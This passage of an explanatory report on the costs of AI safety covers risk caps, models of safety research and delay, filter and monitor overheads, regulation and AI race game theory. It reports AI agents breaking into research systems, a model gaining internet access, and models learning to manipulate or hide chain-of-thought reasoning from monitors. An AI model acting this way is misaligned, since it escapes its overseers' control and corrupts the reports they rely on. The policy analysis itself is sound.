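The last option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep it below, say, 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best rule if governments could run it well, because a company could meet the cap by using safer designs as well as by slowing down. But the cap depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could misuse them.

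A cap of 1 percent a month is extremely loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The cap also applies to each month separately, so the total risk grows over time. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe is about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30.

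Some members of Congress want the government to have similar powers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

### One lab and its chips

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates what rules like these might achieve. The model follows one lab from the point where AI can do all software engineering to the point where it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the lab gets there in 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

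The lab uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the regulator does. The monthly hazard is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the capability of the lab's best model, and *v* is how fast *F* is rising. *h* is the state risk of having such a model, and *k* is the step risk of each further gain in capability. *S* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both kinds of risk by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

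In the main version of the model, knowledge never loses its value, so whatever researchers learn from an early model makes every later one safer. When the lab devotes the usual 5 percent of its computing power to safety, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra computing power has sharply diminishing returns. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, 20 times the usual amount, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

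At full speed, the lab's chance of causing a catastrophe starts at about 0.5 percent a month, and three-quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months. Altogether, the chance is 75 percent.

These inputs are judgments. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which is highly uncertain about both and offered them only as an example. The same example supposes that a good risk cap could lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would achieve this reduction, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for that to happen. This is the "fitted" productivity, and Gan expresses every other productivity as a fraction of it.

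The fitted productivity of safety research may be optimistic. It implies that a year of research at the usual share removes 64 percent of all later hazard. In most cases, Bostrom's timing models use rates between 1 and 50 percent a year. A rate of 50 percent corresponds to about two-thirds of the fitted productivity, and a rate of 10 percent to a tenth.

### Learning first, then catching up

Suppose a regulator promises that the combined hazard from three frontier companies will never exceed 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each, and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. A year is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if US development halted.

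Gan's main policy for keeping both promises is to learn first and develop later. For a year, the lab stops capability research, serves no customers and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, one year late.

The second stage takes a smaller share of the lab's computing power because that power has quadrupled. If the lab would have used 50 of its 100 chips for capability research without the delay, it still needs only 50 a year later but has 400, so it can use the other 350 for safety.

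Both promises hold under this policy as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times its fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the year of learning reduces every later hazard to about a seventh, and by the end of the path the lab's knowledge has reduced the hazard by a factor of more than 100. The total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with about 88 percent at full speed with the same productivity. At the fitted productivity, the risk at full speed is 75 percent.

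Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all of the first two years' services and 13 percent of five years' services. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted estimate, the lab could learn for only 7.5 months, then give customers 39 percent of its computing power during development. At the fitted productivity, the risk would again be 8 percent, but customers would lose only 4.1 percent of five years' services, though still about half of the first two years' services.

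The five-year losses look small because the lab's computing power grows about a thousandfold in that time. The first two years provide only about 7 percent of the five-year total, so losing all of them hardly matters. The losses would be much larger if computing power grew more slowly, and they would also be larger if AI took longer to develop. With 36 months of development at full speed instead of 18, the policy with a full year of learning would lose 43 percent of five-year services, because customers would get nothing for four of the five years.

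It is also hard to see how a company could keep doubling its computing power while earning nothing from customers for two and a half years. Investors or a government would have to pay for the chips.

These losses are not estimates of lost GDP. Gan assumes that AI stops improving at the end of the period, so a lab that finishes late still catches up completely, whereas an economy with self-reinforcing growth might not.

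### When no rule can keep both promises

If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times its fitted value, no rule lets the lab keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the risk 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab does nothing but safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of delay. The threshold of 0.57 is 17.2 divided by 30.

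Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether a cleverer policy could work. The requirement also rises if early lessons don't carry over to stronger models. If half of the knowledge is lost by the end, learning first works only if safety research has at least 1.07 times its fitted productivity.

When the regulator can't keep both promises, it has to break one. In one simulation, a lab slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. If productivity is half the fitted value, the lab falls 33 months behind, almost three times the delay the regulator promised. The regulator could instead keep the deadline and accept more danger.

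The most important unknown is therefore how much safety research lowers the hazard, which nobody has measured in these units. Better evidence would help even if it didn't make safety research more productive, because a regulator who could rule out the worst cases could choose a cheaper policy.

### Which rule makes the best use of a year

Gan also compares simpler rules that each delay development by up to a year. The table shows the risk of catastrophe under each rule. Gan adjusts the underlying danger so that developing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every column.

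| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half of it | Safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 80% |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Monthly risk cap | 65% | 96% | never finishes |
| Only older models may do AI research | 68% | 81% | 92% |

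The minimum-share rule gives safety research 25 percent of the lab's computing power and leaves 7.7 percent for capability research. The rule removes most of the risk if safety research is as productive as the fitted value. If safety research does nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because it only prolongs exposure to the state risk. Gan finds that the rule still raises the risk when safety research has a hundredth of the fitted productivity, but lowers it by 15 percentage points when safety research has a quarter of that productivity.

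Surprisingly, the two pauses reduce risk even when safety research does nothing. They come early, when the lab's model is still fairly safe, and the lab's computing power keeps growing while it waits. This overhang then lets the lab move through the dangerous levels faster, so it is exposed to each for less time. The overhang's benefit depends on Gan's assumption that monthly step risk rises only in proportion to speed.

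The risk cap does badly even though the AI Futures Project considers it the best option. In Gan's simulation, the lab runs at full speed until the hazard reaches the cap in month 13, and only then slows down and moves computing power into safety. It has by then missed a year of learning, and it spends many more months at the highest hazard the cap allows. The learning-first policy meets the same cap but leaves a risk of only 2 percent at the fitted productivity, so the problem is how the simulated lab complies. A company that expected the cap to bind could start its safety work earlier.

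The AI Futures Project, like Bostrom, would rather slow down late. It objects that fixed shares of computing power add most of their extra time while models are still weak, when the time is less useful. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research removes the same share of later danger whichever model researchers study, so the scenario leaves out the help that stronger models could give to that research.

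When Gan lets safety productivity triple during development, the risk cap does slightly better than the minimum shares, leaving a risk of 10 percent instead of 12. Even with that tripling, a one-year pause that gives the freed computing power to safety works best if it starts immediately, when knowledge keeps its value. If half of early knowledge is also lost, the best pause starts in month nine and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In this model, a moderate rise in productivity is therefore only a weak reason to delay safety work.

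### Taking computing power from customers

A lab can also do more safety research without delaying anything. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models a lab that keeps capability research at full speed and takes the extra computing power from customers. They lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, about two months' worth. At the fitted productivity, the extra safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

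When the lab does safety work matters here too. The best plan Gan found puts more than a third of the lab's computing power into safety at the start, then lowers the share until it is back to 5 percent by about month 15. Early on, the lab has fewer chips and a weaker model, so customers give up relatively little, and what the lab learns about safety helps against nearly all the danger still to come. Customers would give up the same amount if the safety share stayed at 15 percent throughout, but the risk would be 58 percent.

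The next table compares this plan with the policies of learning first, all at the fitted productivity.

| Policy | Delay | Services lost over two years | Over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Early safety work paid for by customers | none | 5% | 0.4% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then development | 7.5 months | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| A year of learning, then development with no service to customers | 12 months | 100% | 13% | 2% |

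Giving up the first 0.4 percent of five-year services cuts risk by 24 points. Giving up the next 3.7 percent, together with the delay, cuts it by another 43 points, but giving up the last 9 percent cuts it by only 6 more. The policy that gives up the most services makes sense mainly as protection in case safety research is less productive than the fitted estimate.

Giving up more services without slowing capability research soon brings smaller reductions in risk. If customers give up 69 percent of their services during development, six times as much as in the main plan, the risk falls only to 30 percent. Also slowing research a little, which delays development by less than three months, can lower the risk to 21 percent or less for the same loss of services.

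The lab can free up computing power by reducing customers' services or by slowing capability research, and the better choice depends on how easily it could use its research chips to serve customers. Slowing research delays the end of development, when those chips can go to customers. If customers could use all the chips immediately, they would lose a lot from the delay, so it is better to reduce their services earlier and finish on time. If the lab couldn't easily use the chips to serve customers, they would lose less from slower research.

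The answer also depends on how much of the lab's computing power capability research already uses. Gan estimates that if the share is above 64 percent, some of the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research, because losing a few percentage points would hardly slow that research. Gan's figures from Anthropic's registration statement show that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic should take computing power from capability research, although the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share might be below 64 percent.

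### If the starting risk is lower

Most estimates of the risk are well below 75 percent. The table shows what two of the policies would achieve for lower starting risks if safety research removes the same fraction of the danger in each case.

| Risk at full speed | Early safety work paid for by customers | 7.5 months of learning first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 8% |
| 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
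| 5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

Customers lose the same amount in every row, but the reduction in risk from learning first shrinks from 67 percentage points in the top row to less than 5 in the bottom one.

The minimum productivity for keeping both promises stays at 0.57 as the starting risk falls, because Gan lowers the ceiling too. With a 5 percent starting risk, the ceiling is 0.18 percent a month. If the regulator kept the original ceiling of 4.9 percent a month, the required productivity would fall to about 0.35 for a 25 percent starting risk and 0.11 for a 5 percent one. A regulator who believes the starting risk is fairly small therefore needs much less confidence in safety research to promise a given ceiling.

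A year's delay could be worthwhile even if the starting risk is low and safety research is disappointing. Suppose the risk at full speed is 4 percent and safety research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate. A one-year pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety would still lower the risk to about 2.3 percent. That reduction of about 1.7 percentage points is far larger than the 0.12 points needed to justify delaying the growth-only AI by a year in Jones's adoption model.

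That result depends on two assumptions that favor delay. Gan's main scenario counts no danger after development ends, on the idea that advanced AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. It also assumes that safety research can always remove a share of the remaining danger, but some dangers might not respond to research at all. If half of the hazard at full speed didn't respond, no amount of safety research could lower a 75 percent risk below 50 percent, or a 5 percent risk below about 2.5 percent.

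## What safety measures have cost so far

AI companies have begun to publish what some of their safety measures cost, so readers can check the claim that safety costs little. The **alignment tax** is the extra resources a developer spends, plus any performance it gives up, to build a safer AI system instead of a less safe one. In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano divided the problem into reducing the tax and getting developers to pay it.

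Safety measures can take money, computing power and time, and they can also make a model worse at some tasks or lead it to refuse some legitimate requests. A filter that uses almost no computing power may still be expensive if it turns away paying customers.

A safety measure can be worth more to a company than it costs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used people's ratings to train GPT-3 to do what users asked. For the largest model, this took less than 2 percent of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The models got worse at some standard reading and translation tests, but mixing in some of the original training greatly reduced the decline. Customers want a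 model that follows instructions, so companies would pay for this kind of safety anyway, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that customers never notice.

### Filters and monitors

A misuse filter is a smaller AI system that reads conversations and blocks those that might help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one such filter added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to answer users. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

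A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter much cheaper. They first made it more expensive, by having it read each answer together with the question. Then they put a small filter in front, which screens everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. Finally, they replaced the small filter with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes. Their cost ratios, combined with the original 23.7 percent, imply roughly these overheads:

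| Version of the filter | Extra computing power |
|---|---|
| Original | 23.7% |
| Reads question and answer together | 36% |
| Small filter first, large one if needed | 7% |
| Linear probe first | 0.9% |

In a trial on real traffic, the final version of the filter flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, or 1 in 2,000, without blocking them. Some of those were probably harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals would probably be lower. A service that handles 100 million exchanges a day could still wrongly refuse up to 50,000 of them. Most users would never notice, but a virologist might be refused often.

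Filters against cyberattacks inconvenience ordinary users more, because hacking and programming require many of the same skills, and coding is one of the main reasons people pay for AI models. When Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned from a suspension in July 2026, the company announced it would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026).

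Developers also monitor their own models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which low-compute detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators use more compute and check for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, staff are expected to stop the activity.

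OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and the company doesn't plan to bill customers for it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Even if OpenAI monitored all its work, the delay would be modest. A developer whose computing power doubles every six months makes up a 20 percent overhead in about seven weeks.

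### Removing a dangerous skill

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning something dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it planned to publish the model's weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

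The released model still codes well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring how much ordinary skill the cuts removed would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

But Moonshot gave up little capability partly because it made the model only slightly less dangerous. The released model kept five-sixths of its improvement over K3 in hacking. Reducing its hacking skill to K3's level would probably require removing much of its programming ability, a far larger loss.

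### OpenAI's two pauses

On July 20, 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

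In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each step toward release, as *Managing frontier AI risk* describes.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it didn't give a dollar figure. The pauses affected training, so sales of existing models could continue.

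In early August, OpenAI also slowed the release of a finished model, Astra, because of its hacking ability, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra came out less than four weeks later, on September 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI lost its rank because of the first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't pause because it believed its safeguards already prevented the behavior that would make a pause necessary. In Moonshot's comparison, Astra scored 58.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well behind Opus 5.5. But OpenAI and Anthropic differ in many other ways, and one coding test can't show how Astra would have done without the pause.

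The best evidence on cost comes from OpenAI's restriction of Astra on August 7. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

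The restriction held back little research because researchers could use the chips for other work. It could still serve its purpose, which was to keep a possibly dangerous model in more secure systems. A pause meant to slow AI progress in general would have to keep the chips from being used for other capability research, and would hold back more. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether. If they had stopped progress across the whole industry and it never caught up, later output would be about 0.5 percent lower under a 10 percent growth forecast. At the present size of the US economy, that is about $160 billion a year.

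### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*, the company said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1.

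The direct loss of revenue was probably limited. Nineteen days is 5.2 percent of a year. If the two models brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, and none of their users switched to its older models, the company lost 2.6 percent of a year's revenue.

Investors seem to have worried about more than the revenue lost during the ban. A contract tied to Anthropic's future share price reportedly fell by 3.7 percent. The company was worth $965 billion in May (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A 3.7 percent fall in that value would be about $36 billion, far more than any AI company earns in 19 days. Either the contract was a poor guide to Anthropic's value, or traders feared a longer ban and more orders like it.

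The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated in June that the order had lowered the chance of Anthropic going public before May 21, 2027, from about 88 to 78 percent. It expected the delay to come mainly from having to explain the order to financial regulators, and less from lost demand. By early October Anthropic had a prospectus, in which it warned that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

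The suspension shows what a sudden withdrawal can cost, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a planned delay. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no time to prepare. Testing a model for three more weeks before release is usually cheaper than withdrawing it for three weeks afterwards, because nobody depends on a model that hasn't been released.

### What regulation costs

Official estimates of the cost of AI regulation mostly concern ordinary products. When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it estimated the costs for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software that ranks job applicants. The supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A study for the Commission found that a company without a quality management system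 would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which would be a minor expense for a large company but could be a significant one for a startup.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the European Commission's study objected that the think tank had applied their highest cost estimate to all spending on AI. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to count as high-risk, and many companies already took some of the precautions.

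A California estimate also depends heavily on how many companies must comply. The state's privacy agency first estimated that its rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. After it narrowed the rules in 2025, the estimate fell to $143 million.

State laws on frontier AI apply to far fewer companies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. If five companies each needed 100 people for this, at $1 million per person, the total would be $500 million a year, or 0.06 percent of what the US spends on data centers. They probably need far fewer people than that.

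Amodei supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but in June 2026 he argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. A government agency or private organizations it authorized could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

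Most of the cost would come from waiting. If every model arrived two months late and the economy never made up the delay, later output would be about 1.25 percent lower under a forecast of 10 percent growth, and 0.4 percent lower under a forecast of 4.5 percent. The loss wouldn't grow with each release, because developers could build the next model while evaluators tested the last one. But AI companies replace their models within months, so a review as long as the FAA's certification of a new type of airliner, which typically takes five to nine years, would amount to a ban.

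Tests before release can also come too late to prevent harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during OpenAI's own pre-release testing. Amodei's proposal would also require strong security and prompt reports of serious incidents, which might reduce this danger. But it wouldn't make developers wait for approval before training a model.

### Reactors, medicines and airliners

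Nuclear power is the standard example of an industry that safety rules held back. The cost of building an American reactor rose several-fold during the 1970s and 1980s, and for decades US utilities finished no reactor ordered after the mid-1970s. Regulators often changed the requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. But safety rules explain only part of the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that falling productivity on building sites also contributed.

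Caution about nuclear power has also led to deaths. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the resulting drop in heating use during cold weather killed more people than the accident itself.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half. The law probably didn't cause the whole drop, because the number of new drugs also fell in other countries.

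Thirty years later, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. Much of the earlier delay had therefore come from a shortage of reviewers, and reducing it didn't require weaker standards. AI companies could face similar delays if governments required tests without paying for enough people to run them.

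In aviation, safety probably increased demand. One airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. At the earlier rate, more than 4 billion boardings a year would mean about 12,000 deaths. Cheaper tickets explain much of the growth in air travel, but airlines probably could not have sold so many with that death rate.

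Too little scrutiny can also be expensive. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion. Finding the fault before the plane entered service would have cost far less.

Like airlines, AI companies have a commercial reason to prevent accidents that hurt their customers, who can switch to a safer competitor. They have less commercial reason to prevent extinction, because customers can't escape a global catastrophe by choosing a safer chatbot.

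### Why safety may get more expensive

The cheap measures so far have been filters for rare, narrow requests and rules that require a few large companies to disclose what they do. Monitoring costs more, but a fast-growing company can afford it. Measures are expensive when they limit something many customers want, such as programming, or take away a model they already use. None has cost nearly as much as Gan's main policy would, a year of safety research during which the lab would serve no customers.

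Engineering may keep some of these costs down. Anthropic's researchers cut their filter's overhead more than 20-fold in a year and made it refuse fewer requests. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, which would let safeguards improve along with the models they protect.

But more capable models may make cheap safety methods stop working. Much of today's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers avoid training models on what this text contains, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this monitoring is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out their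 reasoning. If developers can no longer trust this text, they will need another way to detect deception, or they will have to restrict what models may do, which sacrifices more economic value as models become more useful.

Human review will also take more of people's time as AI does more of the work. OpenAI reports that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its research staff worked in August 2026. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, checking everything the agents did would take almost a third of the researchers' time. At 10 days of agent work for each human day, it would take all of their time. Beyond that, people could check everything only if the agents worked less.

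## Slowing down while rivals continue

A lab that spends a year making its AI safer also gives its rivals a year to catch up. If a less careful company or country takes the lead, the cautious lab has given up output and may have made a catastrophe more likely. In that case, Premise 4 fails even if safety research works well.

### Why both sides may race

Two countries can both race to develop AI even when each would prefer that both slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which each country either pauses its most advanced AI development or races by continuing it. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless only one of them races. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's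 payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The table shows each country's expected payoff, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. If both paused, each would get 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, starts from a similar game between the US and China, in which cooperation brings the most growth but each side sabotages the other.

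These countries race even though a catastrophe would destroy both, because they value control much more than survival without it. If survival were worth more than 8 instead of 1, each would pause whatever the other did. If it were worth between 3 and 8, each would want to race only if the other paused.

The answer also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose survival is still worth 1, but one racing country creates a 35 percent risk instead of 20 percent. Racing alone then yields 2.45, slightly less than pausing together, while pausing alone yields only 0.45. Each country now does best by matching the other, so a joint pause depends more on trust than on punishments.

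If one racer is as dangerous as two, a country whose rival is racing should race too, however much it values survival, because its own choice no longer affects the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when to deploy AI. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out, so its size deters nobody. But the catastrophe doesn't cancel out if a country can lower the risk by pausing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's interest at all, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.)

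Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a capability gap between the two countries. The temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. A country that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier if winning brings less advantage. Roussel and colleagues believe that pausing is becoming more attractive because more people see losing control of AI as a serious danger. But much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, whereas the model depends on what governments believe.

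### How a small lead reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced the basic model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, each team chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it gave up for safety, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone.

Suppose full safety reduces a team's capability by 1 unit, half of full safety reduces it by half a unit, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the share of full safety adopted. If losing the race is as bad as a disaster, a team with a lead of 0.3 units can adopt only 30 percent of full safety, because otherwise its rival could drop its own precautions and win. That leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. If losing is only half as bad as a disaster, the rival has less reason to take that risk, so the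 leader can adopt 60 percent of full safety, which lowers the risk of disaster to 40 percent.

The danger increases when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about their rivals. The last result comes from a model in which teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to what their rivals do afterwards. When they can respond, information may make cooperation easier.

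### Bearing the risk and losing the lead

A lab may move too fast even without a rival. Suppose releasing a model three months early would earn a company $10 billion but raise the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the added risk would cost Americans $340 billion. The company, if it is worth $1 trillion, would lose only $100 million in expected value, so it would release the model early. Economists call the cost to everyone else an externality.

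Rivalry can lead even a company that cares about everyone to speed up. Suppose its AI would carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, its rival's would carry 10 percent, and the two are equally likely to finish first. The total risk is 7.5 percent. If the careful company cuts some precautions, its own risk rises to 6 percent but its chance of finishing first rises to 80 percent, so the total falls to 6.8 percent. But if the rival also cuts precautions, raising its risk to 11 percent and making their chances equal again, the total rises to 8.5 percent, even though both companies could believe they were making the world safer.

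*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each of these forces contributes. In the three-lab model, the labs race through the 18-month development period from Gan's single-lab model, with a 75 percent risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a prize worth half the industry's total value.

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. Labs deciding together would accept a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the loss, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points, and the fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5. That lab therefore requires a reduction of 8.25 points, 33 times as much as the labs would require together.

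| Situation | Development time | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace the labs would choose together | 69 months for that lab, 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs race but count each other's losses | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
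| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Rivalry seems to do more harm than the externality, but this conclusion isn't very reliable. Gan set the strength of rivalry so that the labs would use half of their computing power for capability research, so the model can't show whether real rivalry is that strong. The model also counts only losses to other labs, which are tiny compared with the public's. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the externality accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes rivalry and the externality.

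The labs would take almost six years just to protect their own future profits, if each could be sure that the others would too.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more into speed, and existential risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

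For example, suppose the first firm to build AGI gains 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent. Even the winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. But a firm that drops out while three others continue still faces the same risk, so its expected payoff is −90. If it races with a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected payoff is −72.5. Racing remains the better choice even if the firm's participation raises the risk to 35 percent. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, this could help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it.

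Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources increase the risk in a crowded market, but can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because those firms spend enough of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk if only a few companies are competing.

If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's race model they do, but not by much. When one lab cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. This brings only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule at the same pace would bring.

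In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate. AI is dangerous only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

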